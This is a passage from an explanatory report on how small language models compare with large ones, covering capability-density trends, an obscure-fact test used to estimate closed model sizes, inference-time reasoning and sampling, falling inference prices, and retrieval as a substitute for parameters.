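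They applied this to 29 open-weight models as they stood after pretraining, using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density among available models doubled about every 3.3 months. The published version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025). At that rate, the model size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year.

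Part of the rise comes from longer training. As a rough estimate, the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 14 trillion tokens the same loss as a 19-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model would therefore have a density of 2.7 without any improvement in methods or text quality. But density rose more than thirtyfold between the first Llama models and the best of 2024, so longer training can't explain all of it.

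The individual densities are also quite uncertain. Gemma 2 9B has an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model, so the figure depends on a long extrapolation. The researchers also trained their reference models on text prepared for MiniCPM, their own family of small models. They acknowledge that some models have probably trained on material close to the benchmarks, which inflates their scores.

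The choice of benchmark matters even more. Li estimated how fast scores rise among open-weight models of a fixed size. The last row covers his own test of obscure facts.

| Test | What it mainly measures | Models | Points gained per year at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Scientific reasoning | 30 | 24 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 10 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across school and university subjects | 30 | 7 |
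| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.4 |
| Li's test | Obscure facts | 93 | 1 |

Developers reported the scores for the first four tests themselves, and ten models are too few for a firm result on SimpleQA. Still, the differences are very large. A doubling time measured on reasoning tests can't be applied to everything a model does.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found a rate similar to the Densing Law's by a simpler method. Puri, a researcher at RAND, took the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and averaged each model's scores on six tests. For each date, he took the models above a given average and found the size that a quarter of them did not exceed. For an average of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. He found similar trends at other score levels and on each test separately.

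Puri warns that a high score does not necessarily mean a useful model, and says many people suspect developers of tuning models to the benchmarks. His measure also depends on which models people upload. Hundreds of slightly altered copies of one good small model would lower the figure without further technical progress. The best average on the leaderboard was only 52%, so his trend covers modest levels of performance rather than the frontier.

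Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best model that can run on a MacBook Pro, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The best model's score rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months, which the article counts as more than two doublings. But a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 10, so these doublings can't be compared with doublings of density.

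### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Algorithmic progress is the fall in training compute needed for a given result as methods improve. It can differ from the fall in model size, because training a small model for longer reduces the parameters needed but not the training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2023.

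Benchmark scores from 2023 to 2025 suggest much faster progress. One method is to take a score on the Artificial Analysis index, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score fell. Across many scores, the median fall is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is 57-fold. Epoch AI's researchers used much the same method on their own index to check other work. Their results ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, and they considered the method unreliable.

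| What falls | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a given level of pretraining performance | 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Compute for a given Artificial Analysis score, median | 2023–2025 | 16-fold |
| Compute for a given Artificial Analysis score, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57-fold |
| Compute for a given score on Epoch AI's index, median | varies by score | about 10-fold |
| Parameters for a given score, Xiao and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 11-fold |
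| Parameters for a 35% average, Puri | one year | about 10-fold |

The threefold figure leaves out post-training, which has improved a great deal since 2023. Benchmark scores reflect both post-training and any tuning to the test. Reasoning models widen the difference because they use more compute when they answer, which isn't counted as training compute.

Catching up is also easier than going first, because once one company has reached a score, others know it is possible and can train on the leading model's outputs. The faster estimates measure this catching up. They don't show how much further the best developer could get with the same compute and next year's methods. Mertens and colleagues came closer to measuring that when they estimated the gain from shared methods at about threefold a year.

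The method behind the 16-fold and 57-fold figures is also very sensitive to individual models. At one low score level, removing a single model changes the yearly fall from 70-fold to almost nothing. At a higher level, the starting point is Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute, and the result is an implausible 30,000-fold a year. Such cases affect the median less, so 10-fold to 20-fold a year is a reasonable estimate for catching up on benchmarks. A threefold yearly rate is better supported for progress at the frontier.

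### Why facts take up space

Li argues that skills can be compressed much further than facts. A model that has learned to add can add any two numbers, so one compact procedure covers an unlimited number of cases. But no procedure will give the year a particular museum opened, so the model has to store it.

Li cites experiments that put a model's storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A founding year takes about 9 bits, because there are about 500 plausible ones. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million such years, even if it stored nothing else. Better training can reduce the room that grammar and reasoning take up, but the facts still need as many bits. Li also cites a study estimating that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters.

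To test this, Li compiled 1,400 factual questions in seven groups, from well-known to extremely obscure. He sorted them with six models of increasing capability, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question went into the third group if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The easiest group includes naming the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest questions is which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill. Other questions require naming a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. A later check removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer, which left 1,311.

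Li then compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their sizes, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in these scores (R² = 0.91), compared with 52% of the variation in GPQA scores among the models that have published them.

For the test of time, Li used 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. He fitted the formula

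score = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(N) + b₂ × months

where N is the number of parameters and b₂ is the monthly gain at a fixed size. If the Densing Law applied to facts, a model's effective size would double every 3.5 months. A doubling is worth about 4.5 points on this test, so scores should rise by 1.29 points a month, or about 15 a year. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, or less than 2 a year, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

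Li's result does not rule out some improvement. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, equivalent to slightly less than a twofold gain in effective size each year, which is still far below the Densing Law's elevenfold gain.

In *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found serious errors in the first version of Li's study, but this result held up. They repeated the calculation with adjustments for the developer and the model family, without reasoning versions, and without the open models that Li had used to sort the questions. The monthly gain stayed within 0.4 points of zero every time. They point out that Xiao and colleagues never meant their law to cover the recall of rare facts. Li has therefore found a limit to the law rather than refuted it.

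It is less certain that storage capacity is the reason. Newer models often decline to answer when unsure, and Li's scoring counts this as not knowing, which could hide some progress. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's article also suggests that developers may have little commercial reason to train models on very obscure facts. A model could then have spare capacity and still not know the answers. Li's data show that exposure to a fact matters as well as model size. For well-known places and institutions, models recalled the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time, probably because far fewer texts mention the year.

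Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for only 41%. Training can store different facts in different experts, and the router can select the relevant ones. A fact takes up space in the file even when it isn't being used. A model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters can therefore store many more facts than a dense model with 3 billion.

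Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.5% of Li's questions correctly. By his formula, a typical open model with 35 billion parameters would answer about 49%, and several small Qwen models did worse than their size would suggest. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B may tie with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a general index, but it probably knows far fewer obscure facts. Size matters less for common knowledge. A tenfold increase adds only 7 points on the easiest questions, compared with 30 points in the fourth of the seven groups.

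Longer reasoning does little to help. It raised scores by 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models and had no benefit on the most obscure questions. Retrieval can supply many of the missing facts, but only if the model looks them up instead of guessing. Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer, rather than "I don't know", for 89–97% of the obscure questions they failed. For the small versions of GPT-5, the figure was 3–4%. Gaps in a small model's knowledge may be hard to avoid, but developers can train it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact.

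### What the test suggests about the size of closed models

Because scores on Li's test follow size so closely, he also used them to estimate the size of closed models. The estimates are very rough, with 90% ranges that run from about a third of each estimate to three times it. Each tenfold increase in size adds only about 16 points, so a model that scores 8 points above or below the trend for its size gets an estimate that is wrong by a factor of about three.

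| Model | Correct answers | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 0.6 trillion | 0.2–1.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.2 trillion | 0.1–0.8 trillion |

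Even these ranges are probably too narrow at the top. The largest open-weight model in the comparison has 1.6 trillion parameters, so estimates above that are extrapolations. Refusals distort the lower rows. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in one difficult group, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. The low figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is more likely due to similar caution than to a small model.

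The first version of the study estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Its scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so they should have scored below zero on hard questions. Sturb and LawrenceC found that Li's code raised those negative scores to zero, although the paper stated the opposite. This inflated small models' scores, so scores appeared to rise too slowly with size, and the study overestimated the size of the best models. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which they don't consider reliable either.

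Li replied that he and his AI agents had produced the study in about four days. He listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the set of open models used. He agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version no longer penalises wrong answers. He reports that changing the penalty barely affects how well the formula fits open models but changes individual estimates by a factor of two to three, depending on the company. The test is useful for ranking models that refuse about equally often, but its parameter counts are accurate to little better than an order of magnitude.

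### Why a cheaper model is not always a smaller one

When a company's cheaper model catches up with its expensive one, that is weak evidence that the company has fitted the same capability into fewer parameters, because price also depends on chips, serving software, competition and how much text the model writes. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell 267-fold between December 2022 and August 2024. The price fell faster than density rose, and they attribute part of the difference to better serving software.

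OpenAI charges more for its Pro models, but they seem to contain little more knowledge than the standard versions. GPT-5 Pro scored only 1.2 points higher than GPT-5 on Li's test. When both got an obscure question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they have the same parameters. The higher price probably pays for more computation on each answer.

Prices can also fall sharply without a loss of factual knowledge. Puri finds that GPT-4.1 performs about as well on many benchmarks as the most expensive version of GPT-4 from early 2023, at a fifteenth of the price. On Li's test, GPT-4.1 scored 77.2% and GPT-4 scored 68.6%, so there is no sign that OpenAI cut the price by making the model smaller. GPT-4o mini looks more like a small model. It scored ten points below GPT-4o, which by Li's formula corresponds to about a quarter as many parameters as GPT-4o.

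## Spending more computation on each answer

A trained model can often give better answers if it writes more. It can reason at length before it answers, or it can make many separate attempts and software can pick one. Both methods use more inference compute without changing the model's parameters, so someone who has downloaded a small model can use them.

### Longer reasoning before the answer

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, however hard the question. If it had to begin its answer with the result of a long calculation, it would have to do every step within the computation for one token. When it writes out its working, each intermediate result becomes part of its input, and later tokens can build on it.

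Developers use reinforcement learning and distillation to train reasoning models to make good use of extra computation. Users can often turn the reasoning off or choose how much the model does. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, collects some scores at different settings. Qwen3 4B scores 41.7% on graduate-level science questions without reasoning and 55.9% with it. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increases its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many tokens.

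The benefit of more reasoning depends on the task. *GIM* (2026) measured how much each higher reasoning setting raises scores on an ability scale. Going from low to medium effort added 0.42 on spatial and intuitive tasks and 0.31 on logical ones. Going from medium to high added another 0.26 on the logical tasks but only about 0.12 on the spatial ones. World-knowledge questions also gained little from the move to high effort, which fits Li's finding that reasoning barely helps with obscure facts.

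More reasoning can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that the returns from extra reasoning diminish substantially as the budget grows, and that models which reason for longer sometimes abandon a correct answer. This association doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes the mistakes, because hard problems could cause both.

### Many attempts and the problem of choosing

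If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of answering a problem correctly on each attempt has a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20), and a more than 99% chance in 100. Researchers call the share of problems with at least one correct attempt "coverage".

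Two models that both average 5% on single attempts can have very different coverage after 20 attempts. A model with a 5% chance on every problem would be expected to solve 64% of them at least once, while a model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest would stay at 5%. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of Google's Gemma 2B on programming-contest problems from 0.02% to 7.1%, while none of the Pythia models they tested, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved a single problem.

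Someone still has to pick the right answer from the 20 attempts. Choosing one at random brings the chance of success back down to 5%. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time. A reward model, a second model trained to score answers, can choose instead, but it makes mistakes too. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised Llama 3 8B's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from choosing the correct answer on 40.50% of problems to 41.41%.

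Programs and formal proofs are easier to check because software can test them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. However, the benchmark's tests identified the correct attempts, and a programmer fixing a newly reported bug may not have such tests.

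Imperfect tests limit how much a model gains from repeated attempts, however many it makes. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests anyway. The first attempt to pass will then be right only half the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this by running a more thorough set of tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests. Programs that passed the standard tests were more often faulty when they came from weaker models. Several of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the analysis also penalized each faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

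### The claim that a small model can replace a large one

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source for the claim that a small model with extra inference compute can beat a much larger one. The paper compares a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on competition mathematics problems. The larger model answered once. The smaller one either revised its answer repeatedly or had a second model score each step of its solutions, so that software could continue the most promising ones. Both methods required specially trained models.

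They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then used the method that worked best at each level. They also gave the two models the same total compute, including pretraining. Since the larger model costs more to train as well as to run, the smaller one can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

where M is the size ratio, here 14, and R is the number of tokens generated over the model's lifetime divided by the number of pretraining tokens. The study used three values of R. At 0.16, the smaller model can use about 258 times as much inference compute as it would for single answers. At 0.79 it can use 63 times as much, and at 22 only 16 times.

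The smaller model generally did better on easy and intermediate problems, especially when R was low. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little and the larger model was better. This is unsurprising given the coverage formula, since a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 2.5% chance of solving it in 258 attempts.

The comparison favours the smaller model in two ways. It gives the larger model no extra inference compute, and it leaves out the compute used for the 2,048 attempts that judged difficulty. Someone who downloads a finished model also doesn't need to supply the training compute, so the formula's second term disappears and the smaller model gets only 14 times the inference compute. This is close to the case with R at 22, the least favourable of the three.

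### Later tests of the exchange

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim for small models. It reports that, on a set of 500 mathematics problems, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1. But these sizes leave out the reward model that guided the search. The reward models tested had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so even the smallest was larger than the 1-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model was a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Results depended heavily on the choice of reward model, and some did worse than simply taking the most common answer.

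*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also favours small models. It combines a pretraining scaling law with a formula for coverage and finds that a developer who plans to use many attempts at each problem should train a much smaller model, on much more text, than Hoffmann and colleagues advised. Because coverage assumes that correct answers can always be identified, the result applies best to tasks with reliable tests. Even then, it may not hold for hard tasks. With the same amount of computation, Brown and colleagues got higher coverage from Llama 3 8B than from the 70-billion-parameter version on mathematics problems, but the larger model was almost always better on programming contests.

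According to *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), counting only arithmetic makes small models look more efficient than they are. A model stores data about every earlier token and rereads it for each new one. Doubling an answer's length doubles the arithmetic done with the parameters but roughly quadruples the total amount of stored data read. Using a smaller model reduces this data far less than it reduces the parameters. Qwen3 0.6B takes up 1.2 GB but needs another 3.5 GB to store data for 32,000 tokens, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 needs only 8 GB for the same number.

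When the work of reading the parameters is counted, Sadhukhan and colleagues find that extra compute should go into a larger model until it reaches about 14 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family, or 7 billion in another family. Above that size, extra compute is better spent on longer reasoning or more attempts. Their estimates assume a data-centre chip that serves many users at once, so one reading of the parameters serves all of them. A home computer with a single user can't share the reading this way, which makes larger models less attractive there than the study suggests.

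### Whether large models gain more from reasoning

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran the most controlled test of this. They trained models of five sizes on answers from the same large teacher model, once with the teacher's reasoning switched off and once with it on. The table shows how many percentage points higher the reasoning version scored than the plain one when both had trained on general-purpose material.

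| Parameters | General, open-ended | General, multiple-choice | Mathematics, open-ended | Mathematics, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +16.4 | −6.1 | +4.7 | +1.3 |
| 1.5 billion | +23.5 | −0.2 | +19.6 | +14.8 |
| 3 billion | +12.5 | +3.6 | +15.5 | +10.6 |
| 7 billion | +14.0 | +5.2 | +21.3 | +21.8 |
| 14 billion | +8.1 | +8.1 | +21.1 | +14.7 |

Larger models gained more from reasoning on general multiple-choice questions and less on general open-ended ones, where they had less room to improve. In open-ended mathematics, reasoning reduced failures by 26% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 45% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The smallest model gained little in mathematics, perhaps because it could not reliably follow a long argument.

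The 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics, slightly more than the 53.6% of the plain model with 14 billion parameters. But reasoning made answers on open-ended tasks about seven times longer. At that length, the smaller model does about one and a half times as much arithmetic per answer as the larger one. Boizard and colleagues found that, with equal compute, a larger plain model was usually as good as a smaller reasoning model or better. Reasoning was worth the extra computation mainly on open-ended tasks and in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

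Wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, and the difference was largest for the smallest models. Stopping long answers early saved compute but lowered accuracy by a corresponding amount. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that moderate limits saved a lot of computation at similar accuracy, so the value of a limit probably depends on the model and the task.

Large models have a clearer advantage in sorting texts into categories. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), long reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average accuracy from 78.6% to 84.0%, but Qwen3 8B's only from 80.4% to 80.7%. Another method, in which the model explores several branches of reasoning, cut Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 63% to 43%. Reasoning can help small models a great deal in mathematics, but it doesn't help them as much on every task.

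### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model. The price of a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For GPQA, the estimate is 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For SWE-bench Verified, it is 4.7-fold, but that is based on 13 data points, and the interval includes the possibility that the price did not fall. About threefold a year came from better algorithms, and the rest from cheaper hardware and competition.

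The cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because the best models became larger and generated more text. Among the models that offered the best value at their date, about half of the progress on GPQA coincided with higher spending. Among the seven record-holders alone, adjusting for price did not change the measured rate of progress, but seven models are too few for a firm conclusion.

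Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, sees rising inference costs as a serious limit. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all users, but long reasoning costs money every time. Returns also diminish, because each equal gain in score tends to require multiplying compute by the same factor. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained nine points by using 2.5 times as many tokens. If that rate continued, reaching about 95% would take 16 times the original number of tokens per answer.

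Epoch AI replies that the burden doesn't last, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. A 2025 Epoch study estimated that token prices fall 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues get a lower figure, partly because they count the extra tokens that newer models write. Even at their rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two.

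The price data support Epoch for any fixed level of performance and Ord for the best performance available at a given time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that the importance of diminishing returns also depends on how the user values progress. A programmer who gives a model short tasks and checks each result gains less as its success rate approaches 100%. One who wants the model to complete ever longer tasks has no such ceiling and may keep paying for more compute.

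### Long answers on a slow device

For people who run a model at home, extra inference compute mostly means a longer wait. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote 4,600 tokens per answer at an effort of 25 and 11,400 at 100, according to *Exstill*. A device producing 20 tokens a second would need just under four minutes for the shorter answer and nine and a half for the longer one.

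Such a user has less reason to care about comparisons at equal compute. If a plain 14-billion-parameter model doesn't fit in the device's memory, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model that does fit and scores as well in mathematics is an improvement, even though it does more arithmetic.

Running several attempts in parallel can take less time than one long chain of reasoning. When a device writes a single answer, it has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token, and much of its capacity for arithmetic stands idle. When it writes several answers at once, each reading can serve all of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Taking the most common of several parallel answers reached the same accuracy as longer reasoning up to 1.6 times faster.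 However, each attempt needs its own memory. Four attempts of 32,000 tokens each by Qwen3 0.6B would take 14 GB, more than many phones have.

Speed matters less for work that can run overnight. In eight hours at 20 tokens a second, a device could write about 50 answers of 11,400 tokens each. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 92%. If the task is a program with good tests, the owner can use them to find a correct answer in the morning. When answers are hard to check, the extra 49 may be of little use.

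## Retrieval and tools as substitutes for what a model knows

Longer reasoning can't recover a fact that a model never stored. Software can look up the fact, or run a calculation that the model would get wrong, and add the result to the model's input. A small model with a good document collection and good tools might therefore do the work of a much larger one. Experiments support this for short factual questions and simple tool use, but much less for tasks in which the model has to decide what to look up, judge the results or keep track of many steps.

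### How retrieval works

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software splits the documents into passages, and a small neural network called an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, or vector. The model is trained to give similar vectors to passages on similar subjects. The software then stores the vectors in an index that it can search quickly.

When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The software then multiplies the question's vector q and each passage's vector d number by number and adds up the results:

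score = q₁ × d₁ + q₂ × d₂ + … + qₙ × dₙ

Suppose the question's vector is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). A passage with the vector (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.94 and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.26, so the first ranks higher. Real vectors often have about a thousand numbers. A slower, more accurate model may then rerank the best candidates. Finally, the software copies the question and the top few passages into the language model's input, and the model writes its answer.

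*Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst". The search system found a passage that mentions both the slogan and Sprite, so the model only had to pick out the name. A search takes about 7 million operations, while the paper's smallest model needs about 1.7 trillion to read the passages and answer. Retrieval therefore adds computation mainly by giving the model more text to read.

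The index can be large, though. The collection has 264 million documents, so at 1,024 numbers per document and two bytes per number, the vectors alone would fill about 540 GB.

Keyword search is an older method that needs no vectors. The usual formula, BM25, scores a document higher if it contains the query's words, and rare words count for more.

### Early results that made documents look like a replacement for size

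*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a model with up to 7 billion parameters and a database of nearly 2 trillion tokens. RETRO splits its input into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar chunks in the database, together with the text that followed them in the original documents, and extra layers use both to predict what comes next. On the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, RETRO predicted about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters. Across the model sizes tested, retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger.

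Predicting text is an unusually favourable test for retrieval, because the database may contain a passage that closely resembles the test text. The researchers removed near-duplicates and concluded that part of the gain came from copying and part from more general use of the retrieved text.

In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) trained a retriever and a language model together. After 64 training examples, the 11-billion-parameter system correctly answered 42.4% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored almost three points lower.

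In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) used ordinary models and inserted passages from a 1.4-trillion-token collection into their input, which is the common method today. With less than a tenth of the collection, Llama 2 7B beat both Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B without retrieval on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On MMLU and medical exam questions, the smaller model with retrieval did not beat the larger one. Shao and colleagues suspect that these tests depend more on reasoning and that their collection lacked some of the necessary medical material.

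Adding text to an index also takes much less computation than training a model on it. The embedding model used by Shao and colleagues has 177 million parameters and processes each token once, at about two operations per parameter. Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or roughly 120 times as much computation for the same text.

All of these headline comparisons give documents to the small model and none to the large one. They show that access to documents can make up for missing parameters, but not that parameters stop mattering once every model has that access.

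### How many parameters a larger collection replaces

Ning and colleagues measured this trade-off more precisely. They gave five Qwen3 models the same retrieval system and varied only the number of web pages it could search, from 22 million to 264 million. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answers that exactly matched an accepted answer.

| Documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
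|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 16.7 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 32.5 |
| 44 million | 19.5 | 28.3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| 88 million | 21.5 | 29.9 | 34.4 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
| 264 million | 25.1 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |

With 44 million documents, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model with 22 million. On two other question sets, it needed two to three times as many documents to match the larger model. The smallest model needed 6 to 10 times as many documents to match the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which needed 3 to 7 times as many to match the 4-billion-parameter model.

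More documents help mainly because they make it more likely that one of the retrieved passages contains the answer. With the first 22 million documents, the models correctly answered 16–21% of the questions they had got wrong without retrieval, and the next 22 million added only another 3–4%. Beyond about five times the original collection, gains were too small to distinguish from noise.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained their own models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what each had read. They fitted a formula for how much retrieval reduces the loss on the correct answer:

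reduction in loss = C × N^(−δ) × (T/10)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, T the number of training tokens per parameter and R the size of the document collection in billions of tokens. The other symbols are constants that they estimated separately for each test. If δ is positive, smaller models benefit more. On Natural Questions δ is 0.60, so a model with 300 million parameters gains about four times as much as one with 3 billion, if both have trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, δ is −0.43 and the larger model gains 2.7 times as much.

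On the multiple-choice tests, retrieval generally added more correct answers for larger models with more training, even where it reduced loss more for smaller models. A passage about the right subject can make several answer choices more probable, but the model still has to work out which one the passage supports, and larger models were probably better at that.

The typical model got 91% of its largest measured gain from a collection with one token per parameter. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is roughly the size of Wikipedia, or about 12 GB of plain text at four bytes per token. Shao and colleagues saw no levelling off, but they plotted their results on a logarithmic scale and tested collections of up to 1.4 trillion tokens. In Singh and colleagues' formula, too, each tenfold increase in documents adds about the same amount. Someone with limited disk space can therefore get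 most of the benefit from a modest collection.

Retrieval helps even when the model has already trained on the documents. When Singh and colleagues filled the collection with text from the model's own training, retrieval kept 72–92% of its benefit. A model forgets or never properly stores much of its training text, as the limits on factual storage would suggest, and retrieval supplies that text again. This worked poorly for models with very little training. A token in the collection replaced more than one token of training only above about five training tokens per parameter, and current small models have trained on far more than that.

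### Where retrieval fails

A model can fail to give the right answer even when the retrieved text contains it. Ning and colleagues divided the share of initially failed questions that retrieval corrected by the share of questions for which the answer appeared in the retrieved text. The ratio was at most about 42%. Some of the remaining answers may have been right but worded differently, and a matching word doesn't always mean that the passage answers the question. Even so, finding the text clearly isn't enough. The models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did best by this measure, and the one with 14 billion did worse, so larger models aren't always better at using retrieved text.

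Questions with several steps are harder because a single search may not find everything. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", a model needs to know when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, and few documents mention both. The model has to break the question up and search for each part. If each search finds the right passage 80% of the time, three independent searches all succeed only about 51% of the time. On StrategyQA, a test of such questions, Singh and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the loss slightly more for larger models.

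A search can also miss a document that is in the collection because the query is poor. Singh and colleagues tried queries written to resemble the answer, which a real user couldn't do without already knowing it. These queries found better passages for factual questions but changed little on the other tests. Better searching would therefore help with missing facts, but the model would still need to be able to reason about them.

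Letting a model browse the files itself, choosing each step after seeing the last result, can improve a search. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compares this with ordinary keyword search on 500 questions about a company's documents, with misleading documents added for each question. The browsing model did better on small collections, but keyword search overtook it at about 10 million tokens and was nearly 20 points ahead at 601 million, since a model can't open half a million documents.

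Retrieved documents can also be wrong or irrelevant, so a larger collection helps only if the search still ranks the useful passages above the rest. RETRO's predictions got worse once it retrieved more than 40 passages per chunk, perhaps because the later ones were less relevant. Atlas scored 45.1% on Natural Questions using Wikipedia alone and 42.4% using its larger mixed collection.

### How a tool call works

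In simple retrieval, software searches once, and the model doesn't control the search. Tool calls let the model choose what to do. Suppose a user asks which of two suppliers charges less per unit. The harness first adds a list of available tools to the model's input, giving each tool's name, purpose and required information. The model then writes a structured request, for example to look up the first supplier's price list. Software checks the request, runs it and adds the result to the input. The model can then look up the second supplier, use a calculator to divide the prices, and write its answer once it has both results.

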